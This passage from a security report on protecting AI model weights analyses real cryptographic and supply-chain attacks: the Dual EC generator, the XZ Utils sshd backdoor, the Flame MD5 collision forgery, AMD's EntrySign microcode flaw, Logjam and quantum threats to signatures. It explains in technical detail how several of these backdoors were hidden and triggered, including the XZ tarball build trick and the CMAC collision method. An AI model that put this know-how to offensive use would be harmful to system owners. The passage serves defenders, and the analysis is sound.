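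The attacker may be able to read the data key instead of predicting it. If the key management service relies on Dual EC for the encrypted connection over which it returns that key, the holder of d can decrypt a recording of the connection and read the key. The encrypted file also travels over the network, perhaps through a VPN between two data centres, so a long enough recording could contain both the file and its key. The attacker still has to tap the right cables and store terabytes of traffic, but never makes a request that could look suspicious in a log.

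A predictable random number generator can also break digital signatures. Some common signature schemes use a fresh secret random number for each signature, and Bernstein and colleagues note that an attacker who predicts just one can calculate the server's private key. The attacker could then impersonate the server. An identity service that signed its tokens with such a scheme and a backdoored generator would expose its signing key in the same way.

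Few people still defend Dual EC, so the practical risk is an unknown generator with a similar flaw, or an old product that nobody has checked. Some precautions work even if nobody knows where the flaw is. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing a generator's output before using it as a nonce, so the raw bytes never leave the machine, and using one generator for public values and another for keys. Either precaution would have defeated the attack on ScreenOS, provided that the code actually ran.

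TEA1 and the Sepura radio require a different check, because a product can weaken even a perfectly random key by reducing its effective length. The product's label gives only the key's original length. To find the effective length, someone has to read the code and follow the key from the random source to the cipher. Non-disclosure agreements prevented TETRA's users from doing this. An AI company that buys a hardware security module or an encrypted storage system may face the same obstacle unless it makes access to the design a condition of the purchase.

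## A backdoor in login software: XZ Utils

Administrators usually manage servers remotely, logging in with SSH (Secure Shell). On Linux, they usually use OpenSSH, a free implementation. Its server program, sshd, checks each user's key or password before letting them run commands. Because sshd has administrator rights, anyone who can make it run their commands controls the machine.

OpenSSH is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes, known as patches. A project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they publish new versions. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora combine thousands of projects into a complete operating system. In March 2024 a software engineer discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, had used the project to plant a backdoor in sshd.

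### How a compression library got into sshd

The compression code in XZ Utils is a library, liblzma, that other programs can load. OpenSSH does not need liblzma, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that some Linux distributions linked the two. Debian, Fedora and several others start sshd, the OpenSSH server, through systemd, a program that launches and supervises services. They patched sshd to notify systemd when it was ready, using a library named libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. As a result, liblzma loaded every time sshd started on these systems. Arch Linux and Gentoo did not patch sshd this way, so the backdoor could not reach it there.

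A library runs inside the program that loads it, with the same memory and the same rights. The program finds each library function, including the one sshd uses to check RSA signatures, through a table of addresses. Linux fills in this table as the program starts and then makes it read-only. Before the table becomes read-only, a feature called ifunc lets a library run a little code, normally to pick the fastest version of a function for the processor. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how the backdoor used ifunc to replace the address of the signature check with the address of its own code.

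### Two years of useful patches

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the campaign from public records. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the XZ mailing list, followed by more patches. Lasse Collin, who had designed the file format, maintained the project as an unpaid hobby.

In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Tan's patches weren't being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone using the name Dennis Ens joined in the following month. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it and suggested handing the project to someone else. Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appear nowhere else on the internet,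 even in leaked data, so the people were probably invented. *Closing the Chain* (2025) compares the attack with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and labels the pressure emails a new technique.

By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Tan could change the code directly by 30 December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. From then on, The Intercept (2024) reported, Tan could add code without anyone's approval. The account had done plenty of real work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches across several projects.

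The technical preparation also looked ordinary. In June 2023 a "Hans Jansen" contributed patches that made liblzma use ifunc, for a small gain in speed. In July Tan turned ifunc off in the builds used by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Tan said ifunc clashed with one of the testing tools. Cox thinks either change could have been innocent on its own, but Jansen came back in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

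### What was in the release but not in the repository

On 23 February 2024 Tan added several files to the project's test folder. Compression libraries are tested on odd and damaged files, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these test files had no readable source. Two of the new files contained the backdoor in disguised form. They did nothing on their own, because no code in the public repository unpacked them.

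Many distributions build software from an archive that the maintainer prepares, known as a tarball, rather than directly from the repository. Tarballs often contain extra files, such as ready-made scripts that configure the build, so differences from the repository are normal. When Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February, its tarball included an altered copy of a common build script. During the build, this script extracted the hidden code and made it part of liblzma.

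The script acted only on 64-bit x86 Linux, and only when someone was building a package in the format used by Debian or the one used by Fedora. A researcher who compiled XZ by hand would have got a library without the backdoor.

Version 5.6.0 soon caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes. Tan published a "fix" on 8 March that was only a distraction. The next day, Tan replaced the two test files, saying this would make them easier to reproduce, and released 5.6.1.

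### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had also noticed Valgrind errors and high processor use during SSH logins on his Debian machines. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows that the server took 0.299 seconds to reject a login attempt for a nonexistent user with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The extra half second came from the backdoor searching through tables of function names in memory. Starting sshd by hand at first made the delay disappear, because the backdoor turned itself off when it detected signs of a terminal or certain debugging tools.

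Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then found that the tarballs themselves contained the backdoor. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

The backdoor was only in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which had mostly reached test versions of operating systems: Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the Fedora 40 beta. But Ubuntu 24.04, a release with long-term support, was due in April, and Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1 on the day Freund contacted Debian. Ubuntu's publisher postponed the beta by a week and rebuilt every package in it. Debian rebuilt the machines that compile its software, in case the backdoor had spread to them. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found at least 35 system images on Docker Hub, a public download site, that still contained the backdoor. Debian chose to keep its affected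 images as a historical record.

### A lock that only one key opens

People often log in over SSH with a private key instead of a password. Their computer sends a signature, and sshd checks it with the matching public key. The backdoor intercepted the function that checks RSA signatures. If the incoming data contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, the backdoor ran the command. Otherwise, it appears to have passed the data on to the normal check.

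The attacker's signatures used Ed448, an elliptic-curve scheme, and the backdoor contained only the public key. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, the attacker hid this key in the backdoor's machine instructions, and the code extracted it from there. A rival who found the public key still could not have used the backdoor without the private key. Anthony Weems, who worked out the message format, had to replace the attacker's public key with his own before he could test the backdoor. Dual EC also reserved access for the holder of a secret number, but that number only let its holder read traffic, while the XZ private key gave its holder control of the machine.

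The need for a private key also hindered anyone scanning the internet for infected servers. A scanner usually sends a probe and looks for a distinctive reply. Without the key, no probe could trigger the backdoor, so an infected server would reply just as a healthy one does. The half-second delay was a possible clue, but servers and networks vary so much in speed that it proved little from a distance. Owners had to inspect the library on their own machines.

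Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer whose early analysis Patrakov (2024) forwarded to a security mailing list, called the flaw remote code execution, not an authentication bypass. The attacker's command ran without a login, while sshd was still authenticating the connection, so the logs might contain no record of a successful login. A participant on the Openwall (2024) mailing list added that sshd verified the relevant signature before checking which algorithms the administrator had allowed, so changing that setting might not have blocked the attack.

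A command captured on its way to one server would work again on that server, and the signature covered only part of the command, according to findings relayed by the grugq, a security newsletter writer. Valsorda was therefore only partly right that nobody could replay a captured command because the signature covered the host key, which identifies one particular server. SSH encrypts these commands in transit, so anyone able to capture one would probably have needed control of the server already.

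### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name Jia Tan. Freund thought it unlikely that an intruder had taken over an honest maintainer's computer, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over weeks. Cox found no sign that Collin was acting in bad faith.

The time stamps on Tan's changes point weakly towards East Asia. Most carried the offset UTC+8, which covers China but also Singapore and Western Australia. A few showed other offsets, and a message on the Openwall list suggested that these might reveal where Tan really worked. Colomar (2024) then traced suspicious stamps to patches that Collin had written in his own time zone and called the clue a red herring. Anyone can set a computer to a false time zone, so even the consistent stamps are weak evidence of where Tan worked. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought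 the operation's style resembled that of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian foreign intelligence.

Tan spent almost 28 months on the project before releasing the backdoor, longer than RAND allows for a standard state operation. That patience suggests a state was behind it, but one skilled person with a few invented identities might have managed it on a small budget. The case fits RAND's view that planting a backdoor takes influence over standards or widely used technology, but it also shows that someone can gain that influence with few resources when a common library depends on one tired volunteer.

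### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source twice under the same conditions produces bit-for-bit identical files. This lets outsiders check that a published program came from its published source. The usual check would have missed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who started from Tan's tarball in the right conditions would have built the same backdoored library.

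Malka, a NixOS developer, proposed building XZ once from the tarball and once from the repository, then comparing the results. He tried this on the backdoored version and found no difference. NixOS had distributed that version, but its build did not meet the script's conditions, so the backdoor was absent. He then set a variable to imitate a Fedora-style build, and the library built from the tarball was 258 kilobytes, while the one built from the repository was 210. Debian or Fedora could therefore have caught this attack before release by making the second build. An attacker could have passed the test by also putting the trigger in the repository, but someone might have read it there.

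The comparison works only for software that normally builds identically. XZ did so in all 17 snapshots of the NixOS collection that Malka checked, from 2017 to 2023. Python packages, which AI developers use heavily, do so much less often. *No Snake Oil* (2026) tested two tools that rebuild packages from PyPI, the main public collection. Among successful rebuilds, 15.4 percent from one tool and 19.1 percent from the other matched the published file exactly. If most untampered packages fail the test, a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) reports similar trouble with Java packages and discusses a looser test that allows explainable differences. That would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could try to disguise a malicious change as an allowed difference.

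### Signatures and provenance

Checking the release signatures would not have revealed the backdoor. Collin, who goes by Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that Tan created and signed both bad tarballs. The signatures were genuine, and Tan was a maintainer with the right to publish releases.

Provenance, a signed record of the source and build process that produced a file, goes further. If an independent service had generated the tarball from the repository, and distributions had refused any other kind, Tan would have had to put the altered script in the repository, in public view. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on the day Freund alerted the distributions. Even with provenance, someone would still have had to recognise the malicious code.

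Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages were exposed to the XZ attack because they used the library. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes combining provenance with review by several people, tests in an isolated environment and public logs of every signature. It argues that this combination would have stopped the attack, but doesn't test this. Review by several people would have helped only if the reviewers were independent. One of XZ's two maintainers was the attacker, who also seems to have had invented colleagues ready to approve changes.

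### Fewer dependencies and better-paid maintainers

Removing the unnecessary link between sshd and liblzma would have defeated this backdoor even if nobody had detected it. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March, but the distributions had not yet adopted it when Freund found the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that Tan hurried because of the change. An attacker with two years to work could have picked another library that sshd does need, but would have had fewer to choose from.

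There is no good evidence yet that paying maintainers prevents attacks like this one. Funding could have given Collin time to review Tan's work, or paid for a second maintainer with a verified identity. It would also have weakened the argument that the project needed new leadership. But it would not have revealed a malicious file, and a funded project might still have welcomed a contributor as productive as Tan. Collin opened an account for donations only in January 2025, ten months after the backdoor was discovered. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned that strangers had used similar pressure to try to take over JavaScript projects.

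### Automatic detection

*Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) presents Foreman, a prototype tool that looks for this kind of tampering. It records which files each stage of a build opens and compares them with a list of permissions. Because a compiler has no reason to read test files, the permissions forbid it. On the compromised XZ, Foreman flagged exactly the two poisoned files. The researchers wrote the rule knowing what the attack looked like, though it is sensible for most projects. The permissions need care because the stage that configures XZ's build reads test files for legitimate reasons, and forbidding that too would have produced dozens of false alarms.

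Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, test the finished program instead. Their tool, Lily, spends ten minutes feeding inputs to a new version and reports a backdoor if an input produces activity that is both unusual for that version and absent from the old one. It detected backdoors in 90 percent of runs on individual changes and 83 percent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 and 4.3 percent of runs, respectively, on code without backdoors. Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on PHP and two file-transfer servers. It was not tested on the XZ backdoor, which would have been much harder to detect because random inputs have practically no chance of containing a valid Ed448 signature. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say that code which tests never reach should itself attract attention.

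A language model can examine the compiled library without triggering the backdoor. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave models summaries of the differences between a clean liblzma and the backdoored one. GPT-5 judged the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged them benign when it worked from its own summaries, but malicious when it read GPT-5's. The XZ attack was already famous, so the models may have recognised it from their training data. A backdoor that nobody has written about would be a fairer test.

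### One library under every service

Companies that train and run AI models use Linux servers and much of the same open-source software as everyone else. One routine update could therefore put a backdoor like the one in XZ on the servers that run the model, on those that run the key management service and on those that store the logs.

An intruder with administrator rights on a server running the model could read the decrypted weights from memory without forging a token or finding a data key, unless a TEE protected the weights. With the same rights on the key management service, the intruder could have the hardware security module unwrap data keys. An intruder who also controlled the log server could delete the evidence. Having separate teams run these systems with separate passwords offers little protection if the systems all load the same library.

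The attacker would first have to reach sshd. Well-run clusters don't accept SSH connections from the open internet, so even an attacker with the private key would need a way into the internal network. The gateway that staff connect through is an obvious way in, and it may well run the same Linux distribution as the machines behind it and so have the same backdoor.

Attestation might not reveal the backdoor. If the company built its approved software with the poisoned library, the expected hash would match the backdoored version and the check would pass. A TEE that contains only the program serving the model would avoid this route because, as on Arch Linux, no sshd would load the library.

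A company can also reduce the chance that one flaw affects all its systems at once. It could run the key management service and the log server on a different operating system from the model servers, or delay non-urgent updates to those two systems by a few weeks. A five-week delay would have avoided the XZ backdoor, which Freund exposed 34 days after its release. The delay would also have postponed ordinary bug fixes, so urgent security fixes would need a faster path.

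## Forged signatures from weak cryptography: Flame and AMD microcode

Jia Tan signed the backdoored XZ releases with a genuine maintainer's key, but an attacker without one can sometimes forge a valid signature if the signature scheme relies on a weak hash function. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a forged signature to pose as a Windows update from Microsoft and spread. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed a related flaw in AMD processors that let them change how the chips execute instructions.

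### Why finding a collision is easier than matching a hash

A signature covers only a document's hash, so it is no stronger than the hash function. Collisions, in which two different documents have the same hash, always exist because there are far more possible documents than hashes. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find a collision.

MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, produces a 128-bit hash. An attacker who can only guess would need about 2^128 attempts to match the hash of one particular document. Finding any two documents with the same hash takes only about 2^64 attempts, because the attacker can compare each new document with all the earlier ones. A set of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^128, so a match becomes likely when n is around 2^64. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound, because the same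 reasoning shows that a group of 23 people, which contains 253 pairs, has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday.

A forger must create both documents and get someone to sign the harmless one, which requires some influence over what the signer signs.

The birthday bound applies to every hash function of that length, however well designed. MD5 is much weaker than the bound suggests, as figures from Stevens's *Counter-cryptanalysis* show. The times assume a billion MD5 computations per second.

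| Method | MD5 computations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday search | About 2^64 | About 585 years |
| Attack published in 2009 | About 2^44.55 | About 7 hours |
| Flame's attack | Probably more than 2^44.3 | More than 6 hours |

The shortcuts exploit the way MD5 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, updating a 128-bit running value after each one. Once two files reach the same running value, adding the same ending to both keeps their values equal. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found the first MD5 collision in 2004, using blocks whose differences cancelled out inside the function. Their two files had to begin identically, which made the attack hard to use for forgery.

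In 2007 Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, and two colleagues removed this restriction. In their "chosen-prefix" collision, the two files can begin with any text the attacker likes. A birthday search finds a few extra bytes that bring the difference between the two running values into a form that a series of specially built blocks can then reduce to zero.

The next year, Stevens and a larger team used an improved version to create a rogue certificate authority. They got a commercial authority to sign an ordinary website certificate, and the signature was also valid for a second certificate that let them vouch for any website. According to CWI, this led Microsoft and several governments to ban certificate authorities from signing with MD5 as of 15 January 2009. The researchers published their collision software that June, believing the ban had taken effect.

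### The licence that could sign Windows updates

Microsoft had overlooked its licensing system for Terminal Services, which let several people work on one Windows server. Companies needed licences to use the service this way, and the system issued certificates for them automatically. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes the weaknesses that made these certificates useful to an attacker: an outsider could obtain one without access to Microsoft's internal systems, its chain of signatures led up to a Microsoft root certificate, and the system still signed with MD5.

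The licences could also be used to sign programs, though licensing didn't require this. Windows versions before Vista accepted such programs as Microsoft's, so an attacker didn't need a collision on those systems. Vista and later versions refused them because of a field in the certificate called Microsoft Hydra. The field was marked critical, so software that didn't understand it had to reject the certificate.

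Flame's creators used a collision to make Windows ignore the Hydra field. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, and Microsoft's system signed the innocuous one. In the other, the Hydra field sat inside an obsolete issuer-identifier field, where Windows treated it as meaningless data. Because the hashes matched, Microsoft's signature was also valid for the second certificate, which Windows accepted as authority to sign code.

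To compute the collision, the attackers had to know in advance every byte that Microsoft would sign, including a serial number and dates that Microsoft's system filled in. They could predict these by requesting several certificates and watching how the numbers changed, but a request that arrived at the wrong moment would have wasted the whole calculation. The slides *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* estimate that the forgery probably took 10 to 100 times as much computation as the one in 2008. They suggest that the attackers may have had a faster algorithm or a larger cluster, or may have worked close to Microsoft's server to make the timing more reliable.

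The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010. Fillinger and Stevens explain in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that the certificate let Flame intercept other computers' requests to Windows Update and send back a copy of itself. Those computers checked the signature, traced it to Microsoft and installed the spyware as a security patch. Most of the known infections were in Iran.

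### How advanced was the attack?

Stevens had only the forged certificate, not the one Microsoft had signed. But a file made with a known type of collision attack contains traces of the other file in the colliding pair. His detection program tries 222 known patterns of difference between the two files. For each pattern, it reconstructs what the other file's block would have been and checks whether both files reach the same running value. In 0.03 seconds, it found four blocks in Flame's certificate that passed this check.

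The blocks didn't match the team's published method, so someone had developed another. CWI called the design "world-class cryptanalysis" at the time, but according to Stevens's later paper, Flame's method seems to have been less efficient in some ways than his public software. For the first block, his software found a solution with 266 conditions on the calculation, compared with Flame's 328. Flame's method was better suited to large numbers of processors working in parallel, so it might still have been cheaper to run.

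Stevens guesses that Flame's creators began work on the attack before the public software came out, which would explain why they wrote their own. By the time they forged the certificate, though, any knowledgeable attacker could have used the public version. RAND expects only a few capable states to break foundational encryption. Flame's creators may well have worked for one, but MD5 had already been publicly broken for more than five years.

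Microsoft invalidated every past and present certificate authority connected with Terminal Services licensing, going beyond the certificates it knew the attackers had used. It also created a separate certificate chain that Windows does not trust and that can't sign code. The new certificates used SHA-1, a longer hash that was already suspected of being weak. Researchers found the first SHA-1 collision in 2017.

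Banning new MD5 signatures doesn't help much if computers still accept old ones. Stevens notes that a program checking an MD5 signature cannot distinguish an old signature from a recent forgery. Rejecting all MD5 signatures is safer but may break old software whose publisher no longer exists, so he proposed his collision detector as an additional check.

An AI company's servers also install signed software, so a forged update could put an attacker's code on the machines that hold decrypted weights, as the XZ backdoor nearly did. A forged certificate could also let a machine impersonate the key management service. The company therefore has to check minor services as well as its main identity system, because a forgotten licensing server or internal certificate authority can be enough for an attacker to forge a signature. It can also set the machines that guard the weights to reject signatures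 based on MD5 or SHA-1, which protects them even if another part of the company still issues such signatures.

### A checksum that every processor can calculate

Flame ran as a program on Windows. Microcode operates at a lower level than any program. It consists of small routines built into a processor that control how it carries out instructions. AMD and Intel fix mistakes in their processors by publishing microcode patches, which the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) or the operating system loads at every startup. The processor must check that a patch is genuine, because a malicious one could change what an ordinary instruction does.

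On AMD's Zen processors, each patch came with a public key and a signature. The processor hashed the key to confirm that it was AMD's, then hashed the patch to check the signature. For both hashes it used CMAC, which is a message authentication code, not a hash function. Such a code is a checksum that two parties calculate with a shared secret key to recognise each other's messages, and it is secure only against people who don't have the key.

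A small example shows why. Suppose a checksum starts at 0 and reads one digit at a time. It adds the digit to its running value, keeps only the last digit of the sum, and replaces that with another digit according to this secret table:

| Before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

For the message 2, 5, the table turns the first digit, 2, into 9. Adding 5 gives 14, and the table turns the last digit, 4, into 6, which is the checksum. Suppose someone who has the table wants a message that begins with 8 and has the same checksum. The table turns 8 into 2. A checksum of 6 must come from a 4, so the missing digit is 2, because 2 plus 2 is 4. The message 8, 2 therefore also has the checksum 6.

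CMAC works on 16-byte blocks and uses AES instead of a table. Anyone who has the key can run AES backwards just as easily, and can therefore calculate a correction that gives an altered message the old checksum. This calculation is short, whereas matching a given document under a sound 128-bit hash would take about 2^128 guesses. A real hash function has no secret that could leak and make this shortcut possible.

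Every processor needed the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip was enough to attack all the chips that shared it. According to Google's account of the flaw, quoted on the Openwall mailing list, an attacker might read the key with an electron microscope or recover it from power measurements. The researchers recognised the key in an old Zen 1 processor as an example that NIST had printed in its description of CMAC. AMD had reused that key until at least Zen 4.

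In a discussion on an Openwall mailing list, Alexander, who runs the list under the name Solar Designer, thought the bigger mistake was using CMAC without understanding its properties. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the word "key" should have been enough warning against using a published example key. A secret key would have delayed the attack, but Solar Designer has the better argument, because a secret stored in millions of customers' chips is unlikely to stay secret.

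The researchers used the key to make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches for which a genuine AMD signature was also valid. They called the flaw EntrySign. Public vulnerability lists identify it as CVE-2024-56161 for its effect on confidential computing and CVE-2024-36347 for the underlying signature check.

### What EntrySign does to SEV-SNP

An attacker needs administrator rights on the physical machine, outside any virtual machine, to load a malicious patch. On an ordinary server, someone with those rights can already read everything. But AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, is meant to protect against this person, so that a customer can rent a server without trusting the company that runs it.

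The protected virtual machine still runs on the host's processor, so if the host's administrator changes how that processor carries out instructions, the changes can affect programs inside the virtual machine. AMD and Google both say that a malicious patch could expose or alter the virtual machine's data.

As a demonstration, the researchers released a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The patch also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. An attacker could leave out that marking, and a program that relied only on this instruction for randomness would then generate predictable keys, as it would with a backdoored generator, even though the program itself had no flaw.

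For model weights, the flaw matters most where a company runs its model on rented hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes an NVIDIA reference design from March 2026 in which the weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds and a service releases their key. If the virtual machine that receives the key runs on a processor with malicious microcode, the host's administrator may be able to read the key or the decrypted weights. An outside intruder who gained administrator rights on the host, for instance through a backdoor like the one in XZ, could do the same. EntrySign could therefore remove a TEE's protection against such an intruder.

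### AMD's fix and its limits

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, although ASUS had briefly mentioned it on a support page in January. Google held back the technical details until 5 March so that server owners had time to update.

The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates AMD's Secure Processor, a separate processor that starts before the main cores, so that the new check is in place before anyone can load a patch. The first disclosure covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April 2025, so the affected processors now include every EPYC server series from the 7001 to the 9005. In a June 2025 notice, the server maker MiTAC relayed AMD's statement that AMD had received no reports of attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer inside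 the virtual machine would be unlikely to notice one.

According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update alone cannot fix the flaw, because owners also need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. Without it, the processor cannot verify patches in the new format, so an up-to-date operating system falls back on the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. The machine remains vulnerable to EntrySign and misses later microcode fixes. As of April 2026, Ubuntu had finished the necessary changes only for its newest long-term release.

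Customers can check whether the cloud company has installed the fix on SEV-SNP machines, because the attestation report includes version numbers. A key management service can refuse to release a data key if they are too low. The EPYC 7001 and 7002 series don't support SEV-SNP, so customers can't make this check on them. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) forged reports for any firmware version on the 7003 series (Milan), so a Milan report that shows the fix no longer proves that the fix is installed.

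### Logjam and the cost of breaking a key exchange

Weak cryptography can also expose the connection that carries a data key. Two computers usually agree on a fresh encryption key for each connection through Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each keeps a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it, and both then calculate the same key. To recover the key, an eavesdropper who sees the two values has to solve a discrete logarithm, the same problem that protected the secret number in Dual EC.

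In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues disclosed the Logjam attack. Many servers still supported 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, a holdover from American export rules of the 1990s, and an attacker in the middle of a connection could trick both sides into using it. Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on a large prime number, and many servers shared the same one. After a week of calculation for one common prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They estimated that a state could plausibly do the same for a common 1,024-bit prime and read a large share of the world's VPN traffic.

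Systems stopped being vulnerable to Logjam when they switched from small primes to larger ones or to elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break those replacements too.

### Which protections a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that efficiently factors large numbers and computes discrete logarithms. Today's common key exchanges and signatures depend on one of these two problems being hard, but AES depends on neither. The best known general quantum attack on AES, Grover's algorithm, searches N possible keys in about √N steps. For a 256-bit key that is still about 2^128 steps, which would take more than 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. Splitting the search among a hundred machines would make it only ten times as fast, whereas an ordinary search would become a hundred times as fast.

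| Part of the weight-protection system | Typical cryptography | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights file | AES-256 | Barely weaker |
| Data key wrapped with a symmetric master key | AES-256 | Barely weaker |
| Connection that delivers the data key | Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman | Broken, including recordings of past connections |
| Tokens, certificates and software updates | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Open to forgery |
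| Attestation reports | Elliptic-curve signatures | Open to forgery |

A thief who has only the encrypted file and its AES-wrapped data key therefore gains almost nothing from a quantum computer. If the company instead wrapped the data key with an RSA public key, a quantum computer could calculate the matching private key and unwrap the data key.

### How large a machine, and when

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they need many physical qubits, the hardware units that store quantum information, for each reliable logical qubit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that a machine with 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, or about half a million physical ones, could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in about nine minutes on average. The estimate is for Bitcoin's curve, but according to the paper, results should be similar for other curves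 of that size, which include those that protect much web traffic.

RSA seems to need a somewhat larger machine. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine anywhere near half a million qubits, and the estimates depend on error rates and speeds that engineers have yet to achieve at that scale. But better algorithms alone cut the required size by a factor of about 20 in six years. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* suggests that quantum attacks on elliptic curves may have more room for improvement, since researchers have studied them less than attacks on RSA.

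In August 2024 NIST published standards for one key exchange method and two signature schemes that rely on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. These replacements are newer than RSA and may have undiscovered flaws. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in a late round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many systems therefore combine an old and a new key exchange, so that an attacker has to break both.

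The main official deadlines are in the 2030s. NIST's draft plan from November 2024 would discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow RSA and elliptic curves altogether after 2035. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to change, complete the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. In March 2026 Google set itself an earlier target of 2029.

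### Would an old model still be worth decrypting?

An attacker can begin before they have a quantum computer. As with Dual EC, they can record the encrypted file and the connection that delivers its data key now and decrypt them later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Storing a two-terabyte model would cost an intelligence agency almost nothing.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test for this risk. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until the company has replaced its cryptography, and z the years until someone has a suitable quantum computer. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable too soon. A company that takes three years to migrate and needs three years of secrecy is therefore at risk if the computer arrives in less than six years. If it arrives in ten, the weights will already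 have lost the value the company was trying to protect.

For commercial purposes, x is probably small, because competitors release better models and the price of a given level of ability falls. A thief who decrypted a 2026 model in 2036 would get something much less useful than the models then on the market. The old weights would also add little danger if models with similar abilities were freely available by then, which seems likely.

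Some information in the weights may stay valuable for longer. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on medical records or classified documents could reveal them years later. An old model might also help an attacker find weaknesses that its successors share, particularly if the company still uses parts of it. For such models, x could be ten years or more, and a recording made today would be a serious loss. For an ordinary commercial model, the recording would be worth much only if a quantum computer arrived early.

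The attacker would also have to choose which connections to decrypt. Each connection normally has its own key exchange, so one machine taking nine minutes per exchange could break about 160 a day. That rate would be enough if the attacker knew which connection carried the data key, but far too slow to search all of a large company's traffic.

Forged signatures threaten whatever model the company is using when the quantum computer arrives. One successful calculation against the identity service's public key would reveal its signing key, and the attacker could then forge any number of tokens without having harvested traffic in advance. So even a company that doesn't mind losing old weights needs to replace its signatures before such a machine exists.

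Signatures may take longer to replace than the key exchange. Two computers can adopt a new key exchange through a software update, but some signature checks depend on keys or code fixed in a processor when it was made. Changes at that level can spread slowly even when the manufacturer has a fix. More than a year after AMD sent out its fix for EntrySign, servers whose owners hadn't installed a new BIOS were still vulnerable. A company buying servers in 2026 that it expects to keep into the 2030s should therefore find out first whether their firmware and attestation signatures can be replaced.

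## Stolen signing keys: Microsoft in 2023 and its precedents

An attacker can steal a signing key instead of using a quantum computer to calculate it. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major intrusions. The review reports that several sources link Storm-0558 to the Chinese government.

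### How a service checks a token

Besides its holder and expiry time, a token usually identifies its issuer, the service it is for and the key used to sign it. A mail or storage service that receives the token looks up the public key in a list that the identity service publishes, and uses that key to check the signature. It should then check the details in the token.

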